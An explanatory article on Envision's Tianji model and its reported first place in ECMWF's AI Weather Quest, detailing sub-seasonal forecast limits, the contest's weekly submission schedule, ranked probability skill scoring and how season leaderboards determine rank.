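# Envision's Tianji and its first place in the ECMWF AI Weather Quest: what was ranked, how, and what it shows

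## What Envision announced, and why forecasting a month ahead is hard

Tianji is a weather forecasting model from Envision, a Chinese energy company based in Shanghai. In October 2026 Envision announced that Tianji had ranked first overall among nearly 20 teams in the latest season of the AI Weather Quest, a real-time contest in forecasting the weather three to four weeks ahead. Tianji also came first for each of the contest's three variables: temperature, precipitation and air pressure. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the contest and publishes the scores. Envision competed under the team name Arcana.

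### The announcement

The news came out in two versions. The more detailed one is *“远景天机”登顶欧洲权威气象大赛榜首，超长天气预测获国际认可* (2026), a Chinese article dated 21 October 2026 that the finance portal 中金在线 reprinted from the news site IT新闻网. It gives the size of the field, the three separate first places, the name Arcana and the exact quantities: the week's average air temperature over land, total precipitation over land, and average sea-level pressure over the whole globe. The article has no named author, and its only quotations come from Zheng Ying, who leads the Tianji project at Envision, so it is best read as the company's own account.

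Envision (2026) followed with an international press release, issued from Shanghai on 30 October. Envision credits Tianji in the headline with "Setting a New Global Benchmark for Physics-AI Forecasting" and calls it an "independently developed weather foundation model" in the opening sentence. "Physics-AI" could mean a model that combines machine learning with the equations of physics. But Envision also uses the similar term "physical AI", which China Daily explained in January 2026 as AI that directly governs physical systems, such as an energy network. Readers can't tell from either term how the model in the contest works.

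The Chinese text on 中金在线 wrongly gave the forecast range as days 26 to 33. The contest has two forecast windows, days 19 to 25 (week 3) and days 26 to 32 (week 4), so the text left out the earlier week. Readers can check the ranking itself on the public leaderboards, which ECMWF updates every Friday, but they need some care to find the season and table that match the claim.

### The company, the forecasting centre and the contest

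Lei Zhang founded Envision in 2007 in Jiangyin, in the eastern province of Jiangsu. The company makes wind turbines, energy storage systems and equipment for green hydrogen, and it sells energy management software. In 2023 it was the world's second-largest supplier of wind turbines. The wider group also owns most of AESC, a battery maker bought from Nissan. An energy company has reason to want its own weather model because wind and sunshine determine how much electricity its customers' plants produce, and temperature drives how much people use. Envision pairs Tianji with a second model, Dubhe, which it designed for running energy systems. According to China Daily, Dubhe uses Tianji's weather predictions to forecast swings in supply.

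ECMWF is an intergovernmental organisation that produces global weather forecasts for national weather services. According to ECMWF's *Who we are*, it was founded in 1975 and has about 500 staff, with headquarters in Reading, UK, and other sites in Bologna and Bonn. As of August 2024, it had 23 member states and 12 co-operating states, which together contributed £62.5 million in 2023. It also sells forecast data to businesses and runs one of the largest supercomputer facilities of its type in Europe. Many of the contest's entrants depend on ECMWF's data even when they compete with its forecasts.

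The AI Weather Quest opened to competitors in August 2025. It invites teams to apply machine learning to sub-seasonal forecasting, which covers roughly two to six weeks ahead (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Weather Quest*). Teams submit a forecast every week, before anyone knows the outcome. According to WMO's *ECMWF launches the AI Weather Quest to advance sub-seasonal forecasting*, the first year has four 13-week periods and ends in September 2026. The European Union funds the contest through Destination Earth, its programme to build detailed digital models of the planet.

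The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, has endorsed the Quest as a pilot project of its Integrated Processing and Prediction System, the network through which weather centres make and share forecasts. The endorsement covers only the contest, not the models that take part.

ECMWF counted more than 45 teams and over 200 individuals from more than 20 countries in the first year. The Quest's home page gives a larger total of more than 80 teams and 300 participants since the launch; the two counts may use different definitions of a participant. Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Weather Quest*, found that 42 teams had submitted at least one forecast in the first six months: 15 from Europe, 11 from the United States, 10 from China and 6 from elsewhere. A third came from research organisations and about a quarter were students.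 Large technology companies, the category in which Envision's team leader registered, made up less than a tenth, and national weather services were also a small group.

The "nearly 20 teams" in Envision's announcement are fewer than usually enter, since at least 25 teams took part every week in the first two seasons. A likely reason is that many teams do not qualify for a whole-season score, which requires forecasting all the variables consistently throughout the 13 weeks. *AI Weather Quest at mid-year* (Loegel, Talib and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 18 of the 66 participating models qualified in the season from December 2025 to February 2026.

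ECMWF also competes in the contest it organises, entering versions of AIFS, its AI forecasting system. It reported that its team finished third for week 3 and fourth for week 4 in that same winter season.

### Why the details disappear after about two weeks

Forecasters have traditionally used dynamical models, which divide the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid. A model starts with the best available estimate of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity in every box, then steps the equations of atmospheric physics forward a few minutes at a time. This works very well for the first several days. Loegel, Talib and colleagues note in *AI Weather Quest* that accuracy then declines significantly between 15 days and two months ahead.

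The main cause is that the model always starts from a slightly wrong estimate, because weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites leave gaps and every instrument has some error. In 1961 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple computer model of the weather from a printout that gave its numbers to three decimal places, while the machine had been working with six. The second run followed the first for a while, then diverged until the two no longer resembled each other. This growth of small differences in a system like the atmosphere is called the "butterfly effect".

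A rough calculation gives the time scale. Take the typical difference between two unrelated weather maps from the same season as 100%, and suppose that the starting error is 1% of that. For large weather systems, errors double about every two days. After *t* days the error is then

error(*t*) = 1% × 2^(*t*/2)

and it reaches 100% after about 13 days. From then on the forecast map resembles the real one no more closely than a map drawn at random from past years would. Better observations help less than one might hope. Halving the starting error removes a single doubling, which buys two days. In practice it buys less than that, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms double within hours and then spread to larger ones.

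AI weather models face the same difficulty because they too start from an imperfect estimate. They replace the equations with a neural network that has learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Most of them learn from ERA5, ECMWF's hour-by-hour reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. ECMWF makes it by feeding historical observations into a dynamical model, which fills in the places and times that nobody measured. ERA5 can understate local extremes such as temperature peaks and the strength of tropical cyclones. The Quest's organisers also use a near-real-time version of it as the "truth" when they score the forecasts.

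Envision calls Tianji a weather foundation model. Developers train this kind of AI model as one large network on a great deal of data, then adapt it to many tasks, such as forecasting wind at a turbine, sunshine on a solar park or temperature over a city. The term describes how people build and use a model and implies no particular level of accuracy. In *Foundation models in Earth system science*, Su, Cao and colleagues (2026) list physical inconsistency and a lack of scientific validation among the problems that such models still have. They expect foundation models to complement traditional numerical models.

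In September 2026 the same finance portal carried a promotional article, 中金在线's *国际权威气象榜单WeatherBench 2发布，“远景天机”登顶全球* (2026), which credits Tianji with forecasts for any region of the world up to 45 days ahead, at a resolution of 5 kilometres and 10 minutes. A model can produce numbers that fine, such as the wind speed at one wind farm at ten past three in the afternoon on day 30. But because errors grow over time, no known method can tell that ten-minute interval from the ones around it, beyond what the season and the time of day already imply. Entrants in the Quest forecast only averages and totals over a whole week.

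### What can still be predicted

The atmosphere also responds to slower-changing influences, some of which can change the odds of particular weather several weeks ahead, but these only partly determine the weather. Talib and colleagues say that the starting state and these slower influences both provide limited forecast skill. In *ChaosBench*, a set of tests for AI models at this range, Nathaniel, Qu and colleagues (2024) write that scientists do not fully understand the physics involved.

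The ocean is the largest of the slow influences. The top three metres or so of seawater can store as much heat as all the air above, so a patch of unusually warm water lasts for weeks or months and keeps warming and moistening the air over it. In the tropics, these warm patches shift where most of the rain falls. During an El Niño, when the central and eastern Pacific is warmer than normal, the shift is large enough to change winds and storm tracks on other continents.

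Soil moisture works in a similar way over land, mostly in the warmer months. When the ground is dry, much of the sun's energy that would otherwise evaporate water heats the air instead. A region with parched soil at the start of June is therefore more likely to have hot weeks later in the month, unless heavy rain restores the moisture first.

In winter, forecasters also watch the stratosphere, the layer of air from roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up. Strong westerly winds normally circle the pole there. Sometimes they break down, and the polar stratosphere warms by tens of degrees within days. The disturbance can spread downwards and affect surface weather for up to two months, with a higher risk of cold spells in northern Europe and parts of Asia and North America. Some of these events have little effect at the surface, and forecasters cannot reliably identify them in advance.

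The Madden-Julian Oscillation (MJO) is a band of tropical cloud and rain that travels eastward around the globe in 30 to 60 days, a pace especially well suited to forecasting three to four weeks ahead. Over the Indian Ocean and the western Pacific it moves at about 5 metres per second, or about 9,000 kilometres in three weeks. If the band is over the Indian Ocean today, a forecaster can expect it to be near the western Pacific at the start of the Quest's first window. The heat released by the rain also disturbs the air flow far outside the tropics, usually within one or two weeks. At other times the MJO is weak or absent and is of little help to forecasters. It is important enough that ECMWF is adding a forecast of its position to the Quest's second year.

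This helps forecasters estimate probabilities for week 4, but it doesn't let them say what will happen on a given day. To estimate those probabilities, they need two more tools. One is an ensemble, a set of many forecasts made from slightly different starting states or with slightly different versions of a model. If 35 out of 100 runs produce a very cold week, the forecaster can put the chance at about 35%, after correcting for any known bias in the model. The other is climatology, the record of past weather for that place and time of year. If "very cold" means the coldest fifth of past weeks, the chance based on climatology is always 20%, and a forecast is useful only if it improves on that figure.

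Suppose a town has to decide in early January whether to order extra road salt for the first week of February. Ordering now costs £10,000, and running out in a very cold week would cost £40,000 in emergency deliveries and closed roads. On average, the order pays for itself if the chance of such a week is above 25%. The order is therefore not worthwhile at the climatological chance of 20%, but it is if a sound week-4 forecast puts the chance at 35%, even though the very cold week still won't occur about two times in three. ECMWF gives examples with higher stakes, in which a sub-seasonal forecast could show a raised risk of cyclones in north-west Madagascar or severe winter weather in France, while a seasonal forecast could only point to broad regions of the Indian Ocean or to Europe.

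Improving on climatology is difficult at this range. In the Quest's first season, from September to November 2025, 35 teams took part. Talib and colleagues found that only five models did better than climatology in both week 3 and week 4, on average across the three variables. Seven did so the following season.

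## How a forecast is made, submitted and scored

A new round of the AI Weather Quest begins every Thursday and takes 37 days, from the start of the forecast to the publication of its scores. The dates below are for the first round of the winter 2026–27 season and come from ECMWF's *Submitting Forecasts*. Earlier rounds followed the same pattern.

| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thursday 12 November, 00:00 UTC | The forecast starts, and the cut-off for data passes |
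| 4 | Sunday 15 November, 23:59 UTC | Submissions close |
| 5 | Monday 16 November | ECMWF publishes the forecasts |
| 19–25 | 30 November to 6 December | First forecast window (week 3) |
| 26–32 | 7 to 13 December | Second forecast window (week 4) |
| 37 | Friday 18 December | ECMWF publishes the scores |

A competitive period has 13 rounds. In SON 2026, they started between 13 August and 5 November, according to ECMWF's *Competition Structure*. Each round takes 37 days, so scores keep coming in for about five weeks after a season's last forecast.

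The organisers described the design in a journal article, *The AI Weather Quest: an international competition for sub-seasonal forecasting with AI*, by Loegel, Talib and colleagues (2025). ECMWF asks anyone who uses the submitted forecasts to cite the article, and entrants follow its definitions in their own papers. The organisers have also published the scoring code, so outsiders can check the details.

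### Running the model to day 32

Teams may use any data with a time stamp up to 00:00 UTC on the Thursday, even if the data reach them later. Sub-seasonal forecasts from dynamical models come out with a two-day delay, so a team that corrects the output of such a model can wait until Saturday for Thursday's run and still meet the Sunday deadline.

ECMWF's *Terms and Conditions for the AI Weather Quest* (2026) commit participants to the cut-off and let ECMWF exclude a team that breaks the rules. But teams do not have to hand over their models, so the organisers largely have to trust them to comply. A team that broke the cut-off by using Sunday's observations would have an advantage, because its 19-day forecast would in effect be a 16-day one.

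Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, describe how one entry works from start to finish. ECMWF enters their model under the name AIFSgaia. It moves forward one day at a time:

tomorrow's state = today's state + *f*(today's state, yesterday's state, noise)

Here *f* is a neural network with about 230 million adjustable numbers, trained on ERA5. The team feeds each day's result back into the network to get the next day, so a full forecast takes 32 steps. The version that ECMWF uses for shorter ranges works in six-hour steps and would need 128. Schloer and colleagues chose the longer step because small errors accumulate each time the network runs on its own output. With daily steps, however, the model cannot represent the daily cycle of warming and cooling, because its input always describes the atmosphere at the same time of day.

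Each run uses a different set of random numbers as noise, so a single starting state produces an ensemble. The team makes 200 runs for the contest. By the third week, the runs differ widely on the weather for any particular day, so the team reduces each run to one weekly average or total per window and place. Averaging removes much of the day-to-day variation, which is large compared with the predictable part of the weather.

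ECMWF also accepts statistical models that produce probabilities directly, without simulating the days in between, and systems that correct a dynamical model's forecasts.

### Setting the quintile boundaries

To turn weekly values into probabilities, a team needs to know what counts as cold, normal or warm for the place and time of year. Four boundaries divide past weeks into five equal groups, called quintiles. ECMWF calculates these boundaries separately for each variable, place and week.

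Twenty years of ERA5 provide only 20 values for a given calendar week, or four per quintile. ECMWF therefore adds the weeks that start two and four days earlier and later, which makes 5 × 20 = 100 values. For the week starting on 30 November, the sample contains the weeks starting on 26, 28 and 30 November and on 2 and 4 December in each of the past 20 years. The sample holds less information than 100 separate years would because the weeks overlap. For example, the weeks starting on 30 November and 2 December share five days.

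Suppose the quintile boundaries for a town's average temperature that week are −1, 1, 3 and 5°C. Weeks averaging 5.4°C and 12°C would both fall in the top quintile. The contest gives no extra credit for predicting how far above the top boundary the average will be.

The forecasts cover a grid with points every 1.5 degrees of latitude and longitude, about 167 kilometres apart at the equator. That makes 121 × 240 = 29,040 points, though not all of them count for every variable. ECMWF's *Evaluation System* gives the rules:

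- Pressure counts at every point.
- Temperature counts where land covers at least 50% of the area.
- Precipitation counts at the same land points, except where even the boundary of the wettest quintile is zero. These are places where at least four in five past weeks had no rain at all.

The land rule was stricter during the trial phase, when a point had to be 80% land to count. Talib, the contest's scientific lead, found that this rule left few usable points in North America because Canada has so many lakes. ECMWF's *AI Weather Quest Python Package* dates the change to 28 July 2025, about two weeks before the competition opened.

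### Turning runs into probabilities

The probability of each quintile is the share of runs that fall in it. In ECMWF's example, 85 of 100 runs fall in the fourth quintile and 15 in the fifth, so the team submits 0, 0, 0, 0.85 and 0.15.

Counting a model's runs against the ERA5 boundaries can produce a badly wrong forecast, because models drift. A model that runs one degree too cold by week 3 will put too many of its runs in the cold quintiles, whatever the real weather. Forecasters usually correct for this by rerunning the model for past years and drawing the boundaries from these reruns, called hindcasts, instead of from ERA5. The hindcasts have the same drift as the new forecast, so this compares each run with what the model normally produces.

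Schloer and colleagues do this with ten runs from each of five starting dates in each of the past 20 years, or 1,000 runs. A new run counts as "very warm" if it is above the boundary for the warmest fifth of those 1,000. If the model is always one degree too cold, the same error affects both the run and the boundary, so it cancels out. The method needs a model that uses little enough computing power to be run thousands of times. On ECMWF's supercomputer, a run of their model uses about 1/200 of the energy of a run of the centre's dynamical model, though the dynamical model also has a much higher resolution.

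### Submitting the forecast and waiting for the weather

A team uploads one file for each variable and window, so an entry with all three variables and both windows is six files a week. Each file holds five fractions for every grid point, 145,200 numbers in total. Each team may run up to three models. The forecasts must come from the participants' own AI models, and ECMWF can disqualify a team that copies someone else's forecast without significantly transforming it.

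Under the current terms ECMWF publishes the submissions on day 5, two weeks before the first window opens, so anyone can download the forecasts and compare them with what happens.

ECMWF scores forecasts against ERA5T, the near-real-time version of ERA5, which runs about five days behind. The organisers average temperature and pressure values from four times a day and add up hourly precipitation. Talib and colleagues point out that using ERA5T may favour systems that resemble ECMWF's own, because the data come partly from an ECMWF model. The organisers also compare forecasts with other data sets, including IMERG and MSWEP, but those results don't affect the rankings.

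### Scoring one forecast

A forecast of 30% for a very warm week is neither right nor wrong when the week turns out very warm. The Quest uses the ranked probability score (RPS), which measures how far the stated probabilities were from the outcome. It works with cumulative probabilities, meaning the chance of quintile *k* or any lower one:

RPS = (*Y*₁ − *O*₁)² + (*Y*₂ − *O*₂)² + (*Y*₃ − *O*₃)² + (*Y*₄ − *O*₄)² + (*Y*₅ − *O*₅)²

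- *Y*ₖ is the forecast probability that the outcome falls in quintile *k* or lower.
- *O*ₖ is 1 if the outcome did fall in quintile *k* or lower, and 0 if it did not.

A perfect forecast has an RPS of 0, and higher values are worse. The RPS uses cumulative probabilities, so a forecast scores worse the further it is from the observed quintile. If a team puts 100% on the fourth quintile and the fifth occurs, the RPS is 1. If it had put 100% on the first, the RPS would be 4.

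The ranked probability skill score (RPSS) compares this with climatology:

RPSS = 1 − RPS(forecast) / RPS(climatology)

Climatology gives each quintile 20%, so its cumulative probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. ECMWF's description gives the cumulative value as 0.2, which is the probability of each single quintile, but ECMWF's code adds them up correctly. According to the documentation for xskillscore, a Python package for checking forecasts, some software averages the five squared differences instead of adding them. This doesn't change the RPSS, because the factor of five cancels.

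Take a forecast that leans towards warm weather, with 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30% for the five quintiles. Its cumulative probabilities are 0.10, 0.25, 0.45, 0.70 and 1. If the top quintile occurs, every *O* is 0 except the last, and

RPS(forecast) = 0.10² + 0.25² + 0.45² + 0.70² + 0² = 0.765

RPS(climatology) = 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.6² + 0.8² + 0² = 1.20

RPSS = 1 − 0.765/1.20 = 0.36

The same calculation for each possible outcome gives:

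| Quintile that occurs | Stated chance | RPS of forecast | RPS of climatology | RPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (coldest) | 10% | 1.765 | 1.20 | −0.47 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.965 | 0.60 | −0.61 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.465 | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.365 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 5 (warmest) | 30% | 0.765 | 1.20 | 0.36 |

Now suppose the forecast is perfectly calibrated: over many occasions on which the team states these probabilities, the coldest quintile really does occur 10% of the time, the next 15%, and so on. Weighting the rows by those chances gives an average RPS of 0.735 for the forecast and 0.80 for climatology. The long-run RPSS is

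1 − 0.735/0.80 = 0.08

This team has found a real shift in the odds, with the warmest fifth three times as likely as the coldest, and stated it exactly, yet it scores only 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect. To score close to 1, it would have to know which quintile would occur each time, and the atmosphere is not that predictable at this range. The top scores in the Quest's table are therefore small, and 0.08 does not mean "8% accurate".

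### Combining the weeks and places

A season's score has to combine thousands of points and 13 weeks. The Quest adds up the RPS values first and divides only once, at the end:

RPSS = 1 − [Σₜ Σ₉ *w*₉ RPS(forecast)ₜ,₉] / [Σₜ Σ₉ *w*₉ RPS(climatology)ₜ,₉]

The sums run over all forecast weeks *t* and all grid points (subscript 9) that count for the variable. The weight *w* is the cosine of the point's latitude, which corrects for grid points being closer together towards the poles. A point at 60 degrees north represents half as much area as one on the equator, so it has half the weight.

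ECMWF describes this step in two ways on the same page. In one passage it compares the RPS of forecast and climatology at every point in time and space, and rejects averaging the weekly RPSS values. In another it says that period scores come from "mean skill scores across all evaluated weeks". The example program in ECMWF's *Forecast Evaluation* follows the first description. It averages the RPS values of all weeks separately for the forecast and for climatology, then divides the two averages. ECMWF states there that it uses the same functions for the official evaluation. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026), which Talib co-authored, gives the same pooled formula.

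The order matters, as the warm-leaning forecast shows. If one worked out the RPSS separately for each occasion and averaged the results, the perfectly calibrated forecast would get

0.10 × (−0.47) + 0.15 × (−0.61) + 0.20 × (−0.16) + 0.25 × 0.39 + 0.30 × 0.36 ≈ 0.04

That is half its pooled score of 0.08 for the same forecasts and the same weather. The two scores differ because climatology's own RPS ranges from 0.40, when the middle quintile occurs, to 1.20, when the lowest or highest does. Dividing by it case by case therefore gives more weight to gains and losses against climatology when the middle quintile occurs, and less when an extreme one does.

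A team could exploit this without knowing anything about the coming weather. If all five quintiles are equally likely and the team always submits 11, 22, 33, 22 and 11%, its case-by-case average would be about +0.04, apparently better than climatology, but its pooled score would be −0.03. Averaging the Quest's weekly scores would cause much less distortion, because each score covers a whole map of outcomes, but pooling avoids the problem altogether.

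The same issue arose in an earlier contest, the S2S AI Challenge. A participant with the username sergi.bechsala noticed that the organisers' program calculated an RPSS for each forecast and then took the mean, so a few very negative values could dominate the result. An organiser found the argument reasonable. A later study that used the challenge's set-up, *Deep learning for post-processing global probabilistic forecasts on sub-seasonal time scales* (2023), first averaged the RPS over the 53 weeks of test forecasts, then calculated an RPSS for each grid point and averaged those over the map. The Quest pools the places as well as the weeks before calculating an RPSS, so its scores are not directly comparable with that study's, even for the same forecasts.

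Outsiders have reproduced the Quest's published numbers. In the forum thread *Question about Dynamical_S2SDatabase RPSS Evaluation*, Liu recalculated a weekly temperature score for ECMWF's dynamical model and got 0.125, while the leaderboard showed 0.131. Liu had selected hindcast days that were off by a day or so, and the results matched once the days were aligned.

### How errors lower the score

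For a given state of the atmosphere there is some true set of odds, which nobody knows exactly. If *T*ₖ is the true cumulative probability of quintile *k*, a forecast's average RPS in the long run is

average RPS = Σ *T*ₖ(1 − *T*ₖ) + Σ (*Y*ₖ − *T*ₖ)²

No forecaster can avoid the sum on the left, which is 0.735 in the example. The sum on the right is a penalty for stating the wrong probabilities, and it is zero only when the stated probabilities are the true ones. A team therefore gets the best expected score by submitting the probabilities it believes. Statisticians call such a score "strictly proper".

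The table shows what happens when the true odds are again 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30% but the team submits something else.

| Submitted probabilities (%) | Kind of forecast | Average RPS | Long-run RPSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 | Correct | 0.735 | 0.08 |
| 15, 17.5, 20, 22.5, 25 | Cautious | 0.751 | 0.06 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | Climatology | 0.800 | 0 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | Overconfident | 0.800 | 0 |
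| 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | Wrong direction | 0.995 | −0.24 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 | Certain of the top quintile | 1.500 | −0.88 |

A forecast loses little skill by being somewhat too cautious. A team that moves its probabilities only half as far from 20% as it should still gets three-quarters of the available skill, while one that moves them twice as far as it should gets none, even though it has correctly identified which way the odds have shifted. Moving them further still is worse than making no forecast. A model that always stays close to 20% will hardly ever look bad, but its score will stay close to zero and its users will learn almost nothing from it.

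During the trial phase, a contestant named Lu tested the extreme case with real data, putting 100% on the top quintile at every point and then 100% on the bottom quintile. Lu reported in the forum thread *Question about RPSS Evaluation* that both forecasts got the same score, which could not be right. Talib found that one line of the scoring program was not working and replaced it. With the corrected program, the scores for the week of 24 March 2025 were about −1.19 and −1.62. If the outcomes had been evenly spread over the five quintiles, both would have been −1.5.

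Bias lowers an ensemble's score in a different way. Suppose the weekly average temperature at a location typically varies by 2°C around its normal value (one standard deviation), and a model with no useful information about the coming week runs 1°C too cold. It puts about 37% of its runs in the coldest quintile, as defined by the ERA5 boundaries, and 9% in the warmest. Its long-run RPSS is −0.14, a larger loss than the calibrated warm forecast's gain.

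Guan and colleagues measured how bias affected the scores of ECMWF's dynamical model from 2016 to 2024. The raw forecasts scored below zero for temperature and pressure. After the standard correction with hindcasts, they scored 0.07 to 0.10 for temperature and 0.06 to 0.11 for pressure. For precipitation, however, the correction lowered the score from about 0.02 to nearly zero. The standard correction therefore does not always improve the score, and several entrants have trained AI models to correct the forecasts instead.

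The number of runs also affects the score. Even if each run is a fair draw from the true odds, a small number of runs gives noisy probabilities. With *N* independent runs, the average RPS is multiplied by 1 + 1/*N*. In the example, it rises from 0.735 to 0.827 with 8 runs, which is worse than climatology, and the team needs at least 12 runs for an RPSS above zero. The RPSS is 0.06 with 51 runs and almost 0.08 with 200.

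*QuantWeather* (2026), a study of precipitation forecasts three and four weeks ahead, reports a result that fits this calculation. When the researchers cut two established systems from 51 runs to 8, the systems' scores became mostly negative. The researchers' own model still had a positive score with 8 runs.

Researchers can correct for ensemble size with the "fair" RPSS, which estimates how a model would score with an unlimited number of runs. Talib and colleagues applied it to six dynamical models. The Korean and Japanese systems, which had scored below climatology for temperature and pressure, moved above it. The Quest does not make this correction, partly because some entries have no ensemble. A team with the computing power for more runs can therefore score slightly higher without a better model, although the gain is tiny beyond a few hundred runs.

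### Where 20% is the wrong baseline

An RPSS above zero means that a forecast beat a flat 20% for each quintile. In some places that is easier than it sounds.

One reason is global warming. The quintile boundaries come from the previous 20 years, which are centred about a decade ago, so warm quintiles now occur more often than cold ones. In the March 2025 week that Lu tested, the two scores imply that the average land point was in quintile 3.2, where 3 would be normal. This illustrates the tilt, though one week can't prove a trend. If the five quintiles now occurred 15, 17, 20, 22 and 26% of the time, a team that submitted those figures every week, without looking at the current weather, would get an RPSS of about 0.02 for temperature.

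Dry regions can offer more. Where half of past weeks had no rain, the two lowest boundaries are both zero. Guan and colleagues count an outcome as below a boundary only if it is strictly smaller, so a rainless week falls in the third quintile. About 60% of all weeks land there, none in the two quintiles below, and 20% in each of the two above. A team that submits 0, 0, 60, 20 and 20% scores 0.33 at that point just by knowing the local climate. The exclusion of arid points removes only the driest places, and this one would still count.

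Schloer and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results. Their model appeared significantly better than ECMWF's dynamical model for precipitation in parts of the tropics, particularly over Asia, but several of those regions normally have very little rain, which can exaggerate the model's advantage.

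## How scores become a rank, and which rank Envision holds

Envision's team, Arcana, took first place on a season table of the AI Weather Quest. The 21 October article on 中金在线 doesn't give the season, the model or the score. The dates fit SON 2026 best. If that is the season, ECMWF had scored only five of its 13 rounds when Envision announced the result.

### The tables behind a first place

The Quest has many first places. According to ECMWF's guide to the leaderboards, visitors choose a season, a round, a forecast window, and either one variable or the average of all three. They can then view a weekly table, which ranks teams on that round alone, or a period-aggregated table, which ranks them on every round of the season up to that point.

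Each round has eight weekly tables, one for each combination of the two windows and four choices of variable. A full season therefore has 104 weekly first places, plus eight on the final period-aggregated tables. ECMWF also calculates a score for the whole forecasting year.

Envision cites the leaderboard of the "latest season", so its claim concerns period-aggregated scores. "First overall" presumably means first for the average of the three variables. With its first places for the three separate variables, Envision would then lead four of the eight tables if the claim holds for one window, and all eight if it holds for both. The rival team MicroEnsemble, led by Microsoft, was more specific about its result in SON 2025, a season with 34 teams. It reported ranking first for each variable in each window.

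The window matters because teams often rank differently in week 3 and week 4. In the winter season, the team LP, from the Jiangsu Climate Center, came second for one window and third for the other, according to ECMWF's *DJF Awards presentation* (2026). The Chinese article's mistaken range of days 26 to 33 may mean Envision was looking at the week-4 table, but the sentence that gives this range describes the contest in general, not Arcana's result.

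The overall score is the unweighted average of the three RPSS values. Precipitation is so hard to forecast at this range that most good models score close to zero for it, and their scores differ little in absolute terms. The overall ranking therefore tends to depend mostly on temperature and pressure.

Each team is ranked by its best model. In the example in ECMWF's guide, the team CMAandFDU (the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University) has the two highest-scoring models. MicroEnsemble has the third-best model but ranks second, because each team can hold only one place in the team ranking.

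The best model can also change from one table to the next. The invented scores below show what that can do.

| Team and model | Temperature | Pressure | Precipitation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team X, model 1 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.063 |
| Team X, model 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.070 |
| Team Y, only model | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.083 |

Team X comes first for all three variables, using model 1 for temperature and model 2 for the other two. Team Y still comes first overall, because the average has to come from a single model. Envision reports that Arcana came first for each variable and overall, so it did not lose the overall ranking as Team X did. But ECMWF's Arcana page lists three models, and the four first places may not all belong to the same one.

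ECMWF also puts dynamical models on the leaderboards, using forecasts from the S2S Database, an archive of sub-seasonal forecasts from weather centres around the world. These entries have no registered team, so ECMWF shows "N/A" in place of a rank. If a dynamical model has the highest score, the best AI team below it still ranks first. Arcana's rank therefore doesn't show whether any dynamical model scored higher, but such models would appear as "N/A" rows above it.

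### Who appears on a season table

A model stays on a period-aggregated table only if its team has submitted a forecast for that variable and window in every round so far. To be recognized at the end of the season, the team must submit in all 13 rounds with the same model, though it can revise the model between seasons. Teams can join the Quest at any time, but one that joins in the fourth round, for example, appears only on the weekly tables until the next season.

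The rule keeps the comparison fair, because some weeks are much easier to forecast than others. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) reports especially high skill during the current ENSO event (ENSO is the cycle that includes El Niño) and during recent heatwaves outside the tropics. A team that scores 0.08 in 12 rounds and −0.10 in the thirteenth has a season score of about 0.066. Without the rule, a second team with identical forecasts that missed the bad round would score 0.08 and rank higher only because it had skipped that round.

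Under this rule, one missed upload removes a model from the season table, however good its other forecasts are. MicroEnsemble told the organisers that it had to produce its forecasts at weekends because ECMWF's data arrived late. ECMWF's forum has topics from 2026 on possible failed submissions in March and an upload server disruption in June. In January, the advisory board discussed a more lenient rule because similar contests allow one missed submission per season, according to ECMWF's *AI WQ Advisory Board mtg 6 Summary of results* (2026). The organisers replied that they could not change the rule in the first year but might consider it for the second. ECMWF's current description of the rules still requires a forecast every week.

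This explains most of the gap between "nearly 20 teams" and the total of more than 80 on the Quest's home page, which includes teams that took part for only a few weeks or one season. MicroEnsemble counted 37 teams in the winter season, but only 18 models, from at most 18 teams, qualified for the full season table. So "nearly 20" is a normal size for a season table.

The rivals that Envision calls "top teams" got onto the table by submitting every week, whatever their scores. ECMWF's *DJF Period evaluation completed* (2026) lists the seven teams that beat climatology in the winter season, and Arcana is not among them.

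The field has become stronger since then, mainly because new models have joined. At the advisory board's request, Talib counted how many models scored above climatology each week and marked those that had taken part in at least 80% of the weeks. The number of skilful models had grown overall but stayed fairly stable among these regular participants. A first place in autumn 2026 may have meant beating more good models than a year earlier, even if the table didn't list more models.

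### The calendar

Scores appear on day 37 of a round, 36 days after the forecast starts. The first year began on 14 August 2025 and the second on 13 August 2026, exactly 52 weeks apart. Dividing the year into 13-week seasons gives these dates:

| Season | Forecasts start | Scores appear |
|---|---|---|
| SON 2025 | 14 August to 6 November 2025 | 19 September to 12 December 2025 |
| DJF 2025 | 13 November 2025 to 5 February 2026 | 19 December 2025 to 13 March 2026 |
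| MAM 2026 | 12 February to 7 May 2026 | 20 March to 12 June 2026 |
| JJA 2026 | 14 May to 6 August 2026 | 19 June to 11 September 2026 |
| SON 2026 (bridge period) | 13 August to 5 November 2026 | 18 September to 11 December 2026 |
| DJF 2026 | 12 November 2026 to 4 February 2027 | 18 December 2026 to 12 March 2027 |

ECMWF's posts fit this schedule. *MJO and TS forecasts. Bridge period SON2026* (2026) gives 20 August as the start of the second round of SON 2026. ECMWF announced the completed results of the first two seasons on 15 December 2025 and 16 March 2026, each the Monday after the last scores were due.

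The seasons are named after the months being forecast. In SON 2025, according to Guan and colleagues, the week-3 forecasts covered weeks starting 1 September through 24 November, and the week-4 forecasts covered those starting 8 September through 1 December. The two sets are mostly the same weeks, because one round's week 4 is the next round's week 3.

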